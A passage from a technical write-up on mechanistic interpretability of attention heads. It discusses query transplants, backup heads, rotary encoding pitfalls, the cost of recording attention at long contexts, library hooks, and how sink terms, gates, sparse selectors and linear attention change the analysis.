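A successful transplant shows that the copied queries are enough to redirect the heads in the tested contexts, but the queries may also contain information other than the search criterion.

In the indirect-object study, the S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word "John" or from the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from modified sentences. The table shows the correct name's logit minus the subject's logit, averaged across examples, so a positive number means the correct name scores higher on average.

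| Information about the name | Original position information | Reversed position information |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing only the position information made the model prefer the wrong name, but reversing only the name information did not. Wang and colleagues approximate the results as 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is 1 if original and −1 if reversed. So mostly position information directs these queries. Moving such a query into a sentence where Mary and John have swapped places could direct the name movers to the wrong name, much as copying an attention row could.

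The position information appears to be relative. When Wang and colleagues took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of "John", the logit difference was 3.57, compared with 3.56 before. A query of this kind can still work when moved to a longer text, but not when the order of the names changes.

Filter heads have a weaker form of the same problem. When a transplant failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the source answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that earlier filter heads had written information about the source answer into the residual stream, and that later filter heads included it in their queries. To reduce this effect, the researchers averaged the queries from several versions of each source prompt, with the answer in a different position in each version. Averaging raised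 the causality score by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the scores in the table above use it.

The queries can also contain information about the task. Queries from prompts that asked for the first or last item of a category worked well within the same task but poorly in others, perhaps because they mixed the category with the instruction to choose the first or last match.

A researcher can try to isolate the criterion by copying only part of the query. Sen Sharma and colleagues split each head's merged query-key matrix into singular components and learned which ones to transfer. Using only the selected components of the filter heads, they scored 0.766 on object categories and 0.752 on professions, without averaging over source prompts. Averaging alone adds 7 to 10 points, so these scores are close to what we would expect from whole queries without averaging. Much of the criterion seems to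 lie in a smaller part of each query, which fits the finding that single categories had rank 1 in Llama 3.1-8B.

### Backup heads

The 0.863 for object categories comes from patching 79 heads together. It doesn't show that the model relies on any single head, or that each head represents the full condition.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they removed all three name movers. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads, which they call backup name movers, had taken over. Before the removal, some of these had behaved much like name movers, while others had attended to both names equally or mainly to the subject.

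Wang and colleagues suspected that this resulted from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for individual heads in several models, especially in later layers, though it was usually incomplete.

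Because of this compensation, a test on a single head can have no effect even if the model normally uses that head or its query contains the criterion. Patching a group of heads reduces this problem, but the result then applies to the group rather than to any one head.

A head can also contribute to a task even when moving its query has little effect. Removing 79 function vector heads, which represent the task shown in a prompt's examples, lowered accuracy on object categories to 88.3%, but moving their queries gave a causality score of only 0.002. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that these heads contribute indirectly, perhaps by representing the format of the answer.

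*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests separately whether a model needs a set of heads and whether activations from those heads can redirect the model on another prompt. As a control, it also copies a prompt's own activations back into that prompt, a check that is useful for query transplants. The output should stay the same. If it changes, the patching procedure is faulty.

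### Unnatural combinations

In a patched run, the query comes from one text and the keys from another. Each occurs naturally, but the model might never produce them together. After we patch queries between the two lists in our example, some heads have queries for a fruit while the residual stream at the same position still indicates a vehicle.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many kinds of intervention push a model's activations outside their normal range. This can be harmless, but it can also activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute about one form of this problem. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can produce the expected answer through a normally dormant pathway, while Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens.

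Such problems are likely with added queries because the sum can be much longer than an ordinary query. Averaging the two queries would avoid the extra length but halve each match score. In a list with one fruit and no vehicle, the sum (8, 8, 0, 0) gives the fruit 0.948 of the attention, and the average (4, 4, 0, 0) gives it 0.711. An experiment with both versions would show how much the result depends on the query's length.

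For ordinary transplants, the evidence from filter heads is fairly reassuring. The heads attend to the target after patching, swapping the target's key moves the model's choice, and ablating the heads in normal runs causes errors. Together, these results are more convincing than a high causality score alone, because an explanation based on a dormant pathway would have to account for all three.

### Copying before or after rotary encoding

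In a model with rotary encoding, the result of a transplant can depend on when the researcher saves the query. Suppose the source query is at position 30 and the destination query is at position 50. If the researcher copies the query after rotation, it still has the rotation for position 30. Its unscaled score with a key at position j is

q^T R_(j−30) k instead of q^T R_(j−50) k

A key at position 45 is 5 tokens before the destination query, but the head would score it as if it came 15 tokens after the query. The causal mask blocks attention to later tokens in normal use, so the head never learned to score keys at such distances.

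Copying the query before rotation avoids this, because the model then rotates it for its new position. Sen Sharma and colleagues copy queries this way and conclude from the successful transplants that filter heads are largely insensitive to position. The results with longer lists and different layouts support this conclusion, but all these prompts are short, so no item is thousands of tokens away from the query.

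*How VLMs Plan What's Next* copies queries after rotation, but takes them from the same token position in the source run. The rotation is therefore correct, and copying the queries before rotation would give the same scores.

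## How do long contexts and newer attention designs change the choice?

Most interpretability work uses short texts, where recording every attention pattern is easy. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge for the field. With long texts, the patterns may be too large to store, and the software that runs the model may never write them out. Many recent models also change the attention formula, which can affect what a row of the pattern shows.

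### What each recording costs

For a text of n tokens, a head's causal attention pattern has n(n + 1)/2 weights. If the head dimension is 128, its query vectors contain 128n numbers in total.

| Tokens | Weights in the pattern | Numbers in the queries |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 153 | 2,176 |
| 255 | 32,640 | 32,640 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 128,000 |
| 100,000 | about 5 billion | 12.8 million |

At two bytes per number, the pattern in the last row takes 10 GB and the queries take about 26 MB. The pattern is smaller than the queries only below about 256 tokens, but many demonstrations use far fewer tokens than that. For example, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) captures the patterns of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on a 17-token prompt.

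Computing the attention pattern requires both queries and keys, so a fair comparison includes both. The table shows the totals for all heads in Llama-70B (80 layers of 64 heads) on a text of 100,000 tokens.

| Recording | Size |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 51 TB |
| Queries | 131 GB |
| Keys | 16 GB |
| Residual stream at the input to each attention layer | 131 GB |

The keys take less space than the queries because eight heads share each set of keys. The researcher could recompute both from the residual stream, which takes as much space as the queries.

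These totals matter only if the researcher wants many rows. If the goal is to see which tokens each head attends to from the last position, saving one row per head takes less storage. Each row has 100,000 weights and takes 200 KB, so the rows for all 5,120 heads take about 1 GB. Recomputing them later would require all 16 GB of keys.

### Fused kernels and recomputation

A simple implementation of attention writes the whole pattern to the GPU's main memory and reads it back to average the values. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the GPU spends most of its time on these transfers rather than on arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a fused kernel, a single GPU program that does all the steps. It loads the queries, keys and values in blocks small enough for the GPU's fast memory and writes only the result to main memory.

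Softmax requires a total over the whole row, but the kernel processes only one block at a time. For each row, it therefore keeps the largest score so far, m, and the running sum of exp(s − m), ℓ. In the worked example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, suppose the first block holds positions 1 and 2. Then m = 2 and ℓ = 1 + exp(−1) = 1.368. The second block adds exp(−2) = 0.135, so ℓ becomes 1.503, and the weight on position 1 is 1/1.503 = 0.665, as before. If a later block contains a higher score, the kernel rescales the running sum and the partial output. The result is the same as in the simple implementation, apart from rounding.

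Training needs the attention weights a second time to compute gradients. The kernel recomputes them from the queries and keys instead of storing them. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports a memory saving of 10 to 20 times, depending on the length of the text.

A researcher can do the same. If they save the queries and keys from a fast run, they can later compute any weight as

A_ij = exp(s_ij − m_i) / ℓ_i

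Without m_i and ℓ_i, the researcher has to compute the scores for the whole row first, which takes only 12.8 million multiplications at 100,000 tokens. They can also process the text in blocks and keep a summary, such as the ten largest weights in each row, so they never have to store the full pattern. The researcher captures queries here only to compute attention patterns, so the queries' arbitrary coordinates don't matter.

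### What current libraries provide

Most open models run through Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its documentation page *Attention backends* lists several implementations of attention, including FlashAttention and a basic one called "eager", which builds the full attention matrix. Users can switch between them without reloading the model.

Users can also register a custom attention function. The library passes it the queries, keys and values, so it can save the queries and keys and then call a fast kernel. Returning the attention weights is optional. But if the user doesn't register a mask function under the same name, the library passes no mask, and the head could then attend to later tokens without any error message.

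nnsight lets researchers read and edit values inside a running model, and can trace individual steps within a layer. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents a wrapper that gives these values the same names across models. It can read and overwrite attention patterns, but only with the slower eager implementation. Access depends on the name of a variable in the model's code, so a new release of Transformers can break it. Dumas lists direct access to queries, keys and values as future work.

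TransformerLens, another widely used library, offers named points called hooks, at which a researcher can save or replace a value. According to its 2026 source code, the relevant hooks are:

| Hook | Value |
|---|---|
| hook_q | The query before normalisation and RoPE |
| hook_rot_q | The query after both, in models with RoPE |
| hook_attn_scores | The scores after masking, before softmax |
| hook_pattern | The weights after softmax |

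TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that users can save memory by caching only selected hooks. Even then, the code builds the full score matrix for each layer as it runs. At 100,000 tokens, that matrix has 10 billion entries per head, including those the mask then blocks.

### Queries saved at the wrong stage

In a model with RoPE, computing attention scores by multiplying the saved values of hook_q and its counterpart for keys is a common mistake, because it leaves out the rotation. Suppose d_head is 4, the query before rotation is (6, 0, 0, 0), and the keys at the current position and three tokens back are both (1, 0, 0, 0) before rotation. The first pair of coordinates turns by one radian per position.

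| | Current position | Three tokens back |
|---|---|---|
| Score without rotation | 3 | 3 |
| Weight without rotation | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correct score | 3 | 3 cos(3) = −2.97 |
| Correct weight | 0.997 | 0.003 |

The mistaken calculation suggests that the head attends equally to the two positions, when it attends almost entirely to one. Combining a rotated query with unrotated keys is also wrong, because the scores then depend on the query's position in the text. Leaving out normalisation makes the scores depend on the query vector's original length, which the model discards.

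Recomputing attention takes extra steps in some models. Gemma 2 limits its scores with a soft cap, replacing each score s with c tanh(s/c), so a score of 50 becomes about 38 if c is 50. Other models have layers in which a head can attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the recomputation must use the same window.

A researcher can easily detect these mistakes by recomputing a few rows on a short text and comparing them with the patterns from an eager run. The query before rotation is still the right one to copy into another context, so a researcher may need both the rotated and unrotated versions.

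TransformerLens also has an option, off by default, that replaces a head's query and key weights with a different pair that produces the same attention patterns. Queries saved with the option on are in different coordinates from queries saved with it off.

### Designs that change the formula

The argument that a query acts only through its attention row assumes ordinary softmax attention. Recent models modify this in several ways.

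| Design | Change | Does the row carry the query's whole effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped queries | Several heads share keys and values | Yes |
| Sink term | The softmax total includes an extra learned term | Yes, if the row keeps its original sum |
| Output gate | The current position scales the head's result | Yes, but the current position also acts through the gate |
| Separate selector | The model excludes most positions before softmax | Yes, on the text where it was recorded |
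| Linear attention | There is no softmax | There is no softmax row, but implied weights can carry it |

With grouped queries, several heads share a set of keys, but each head still has its own query and pattern. Models from Llama-2-70B to OpenAI's gpt-oss use this design to shrink the cache, and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites the method. The only new difficulty in recomputing a pattern is matching each head with the right keys. In Llama-2-70B, the first eight heads of a layer share the first set of keys, so pairing the second head with the second set would give plausible but wrong weights.

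### Sink terms

As *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes, gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash add one learned number per head, b, to the softmax total:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

The extra term takes a share of the attention but has no value vector. *Heads of Security* (2026) notes that gpt-oss discards this share without rescaling the other weights, so a head can give every token little weight.

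In the worked example, setting b = 2 would change the weights from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.400, 0.147 and 0.054. The new weights sum to 0.60, and the sink term takes the remaining 0.40. The query still affects the output only through these weights.

The row now contains more information about the query, because the missing share fixes the overall level of the scores:

s_ij = b + log(A_ij / (1 − Σ_m A_im))

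Ordinary softmax gives the same weights for scores of 5, 4 and 3 as for −1, −2 and −3. Adding exp(b) to the denominator, with b = 2, makes the weights sum to 0.97 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. The attention row and the keys therefore determine the query's component in the span of the keys, rather than just in the span of their differences. When d_head is 128, recovering the full query takes at least 128 positions instead of 129. The single weight at the first position of a text also depends on the query.

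Rescaling the row to sum to one would erase this information and misstate how much the head copied. One of nnterp's automatic tests checks that attention weights sum to one, so a correct gpt-oss row would fail it once the sink's share is removed. Dumas lists attention patterns for gpt-oss as unfinished but doesn't give the reason.

A sink term doesn't necessarily stop heads from attending to the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that heads in gpt-oss-20b, which has a sink term, still do so, particularly in the middle layers. The paper suggests that the model uses the first token to add a constant vector, which the sink term can't do because it has no value vector. This is a hypothesis, but researchers still can't assume that all the remaining attention on real tokens reflects the text's content.

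### Output gates

An output gate multiplies the head's result by numbers between 0 and 1 before W_O:

r_i = g_i ⊙ Σ_j A_ij v_j, where g_i = σ(W_g x_i)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates, σ is the sigmoid function, and W_g is an extra learned matrix. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the gate in several positions and found no attention sink in models with a sparse gate in this position. Closing the gate reduces a head's contribution to almost nothing, so the head doesn't have to put its attention on a token with a short value vector. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that gating reduced attention to the first token from 47% to under 5%, with an average gate value of about 0.12. It also reports that Qwen3-Next uses the method.

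The gate depends on x_i, the residual stream at the query position, rather than on q_i, although the gate papers call it "query-dependent". Changing only q_i still affects the output only through the attention row, but changing x_i can now affect what the head writes even if the row and all the values stay the same. For example, if the row stays fixed with a weight of 0.665 on position 1, a gate of 0.9 in every coordinate would pass on 0.60 of that position's value, and a gate of 0.12 would pass on 0.08.

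This widens the gap between attention and use, so the gate is worth recording. The gate also complicates query transplants. If a researcher copies a query for "fruit" into a prompt that asks for a vehicle, the head may attend to the fruit, but the gate still comes from the vehicle prompt. If the transplant fails, the query could be wrong or the gate could have blocked the result. Copying the gate as well would help distinguish these cases.

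The gate also changes the OV circuit from the fixed matrix W_O W_V to W_O G_i W_V, where G_i is a diagonal matrix containing the gate's values at position i. An attended token can therefore have different effects at different query positions even when its attention weight is the same.

### Sparse attention with a selector

Sparse attention reduces the cost of long texts by letting each position attend to only some of the earlier ones. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduced and which GLM-5.1 also uses according to *HiSparse* (2026), a small component called a lightning indexer chooses them. Its score for position s from position t is

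I_ts = Σ_h w_th ReLU(q^I_th · k^I_s)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The indexer's queries and keys come from separate projections, not from the main attention (*AttentionIndex*, 2026). The model keeps the positions with the highest scores, 2,048 in the configuration that *IndexCache* (2026) describes, and applies softmax only to those.

For example, suppose an indexer has two heads with weights w = (0.5, 2) and can keep two of three positions. The main attention scores come from the worked example.

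| Position | Indexer dot products | Indexer score | Main score | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 4, −1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.269 |

The main query matches position 1 best, but the indexer excludes it. A researcher who saved the main queries and keys and applied softmax over all three positions would calculate an attention weight of 0.665 for position 1, which the head couldn't read.

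Given the value vectors, the final attention row, including its zeros, still determines the head's output, and the main query affects that output only through this row. But an excluded position gets zero weight however well the main query matches it, so the row doesn't show how well they match. To explain why a position was excluded, a researcher needs the indexer's queries, keys and weights.

The same applies to moving a query into a new text. At position 100,000, the indexer excludes about 98% of the visible positions, and a new main query can't attend to any of them. A transplant might fail simply because the indexer, which still uses the destination's query, didn't select the target. To avoid this, the researcher could transplant the indexer's queries and weights too, or add the target to the selected set by hand.

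DeepSeek trained the indexer to imitate the main attention, so the two should usually agree. IndexCache explains that the training target combines the attention of all heads in a layer. A token that matters to only one head could therefore get a low indexer score and be left out, although this may be rare because the indexer selects 2,048 tokens.

Some selectors use the main query itself. HiSparse describes Quest, a method for models trained with full attention. Quest divides the cache into pages and stores the minimum and maximum of each key coordinate in a page. From these it calculates an upper bound on the score that any key in the page could have with the current query, and it keeps the pages with the highest bounds. A new query can therefore change both the selected positions and their weights, as the final row shows.

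Each dot product in the indexer's score is bilinear in the layer's input, like an attention score, so a researcher could use QK attribution to split it into feature pairs. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) describes the whole score as bilinear, but the score also includes a ReLU and weights that depend on the current position. The researcher could apply the ReLU and the weights after the split to explain the indexer's selections.

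Sparse attention patterns are smaller than full ones but still large. At 100,000 tokens, 2,048 weights per row come to about 200 million numbers per head, 16 times as many as in the queries at d_head = 128. The selected positions need storing only once per layer because all the heads share them.

Software that speeds up selection adds a further complication. IndexCache reuses selections across layers, so an exclusion may come from another layer's indexer. AttentionIndex approximates the indexer's search and measures how many of the original choices it recovers. Patterns recorded with an approximate search may therefore differ from the reference model's.

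### Linear attention and hybrids

Removing softmax turns attention into a recurrent network, as *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) shows. Leaving out scaling, the head's result is

r_i = Σ_j (q_i · k_j) v_j = S_i q_i, where S_i = S_(i−1) + v_i k_i^T

The model can update the matrix S_i at each token and then discard that token's key and value. It never computes a weight for each earlier position, but a researcher who saves the queries and keys can compute the implied weights, q_i · k_j.

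Unlike the weights in an attention pattern, these weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. In the worked example, the query (4, 2, 6, 0) gives weights of 4, 2 and 0, and the query (4, −2, −6, 0) gives 4, −2 and 0. Doubling the query doubles the output, whereas with softmax it would concentrate attention on position 1. In this simple form, the query still affects the output only through the implied row.

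Most recent versions also let the state decay. Mamba, a recurrent model introduced as an alternative to transformers, has an implied weight of

α_ij = C_i A_i A_(i−1) … A_(j+1) B_j

for each channel, where C_i plays the role of the query, B_j that of the key, and each A controls how much of the state survives a token. If C_i = 2, B_j = 3 and three later tokens each keep half of the state, the weight is 2 × 0.5³ × 3 = 0.75. If one of those tokens kept only a tenth, it would be 0.15. In softmax attention, adding a token leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged. In Mamba, a token that clears the state reduces the weights of everything before it but nothing after it. The researcher therefore needs the decay factors as well as C and B.

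*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) plots these implied weights for a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and finds them similar to the patterns of Pythia-160M. But the plots show absolute values rescaled to a common range, so the rows 4, 2, 0 and 4, −2, 0 would look identical, even though position 2 pushes the output in opposite directions in the two cases. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the two models use context in the same way.

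*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the calculation to the gates, convolutions and normalisation around the recurrent layer, which gives a fuller account of how each position contributed to the output. However, the implied weights then combine the match between positions with the gate's effect, so a small weight could mean a poor match or a nearly closed gate. Distinguishing the two requires examining the components separately.

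Hybrid models combine linear and softmax attention layers. In Qwen3-Next, three out of four layers use a form of linear attention and the fourth uses gated softmax attention. A tool that records only softmax patterns would miss three quarters of the layers that move information between positions. Similarly, when TransformerLens measures how strongly pairs of heads can interact in a hybrid model, it includes only the softmax attention layers.
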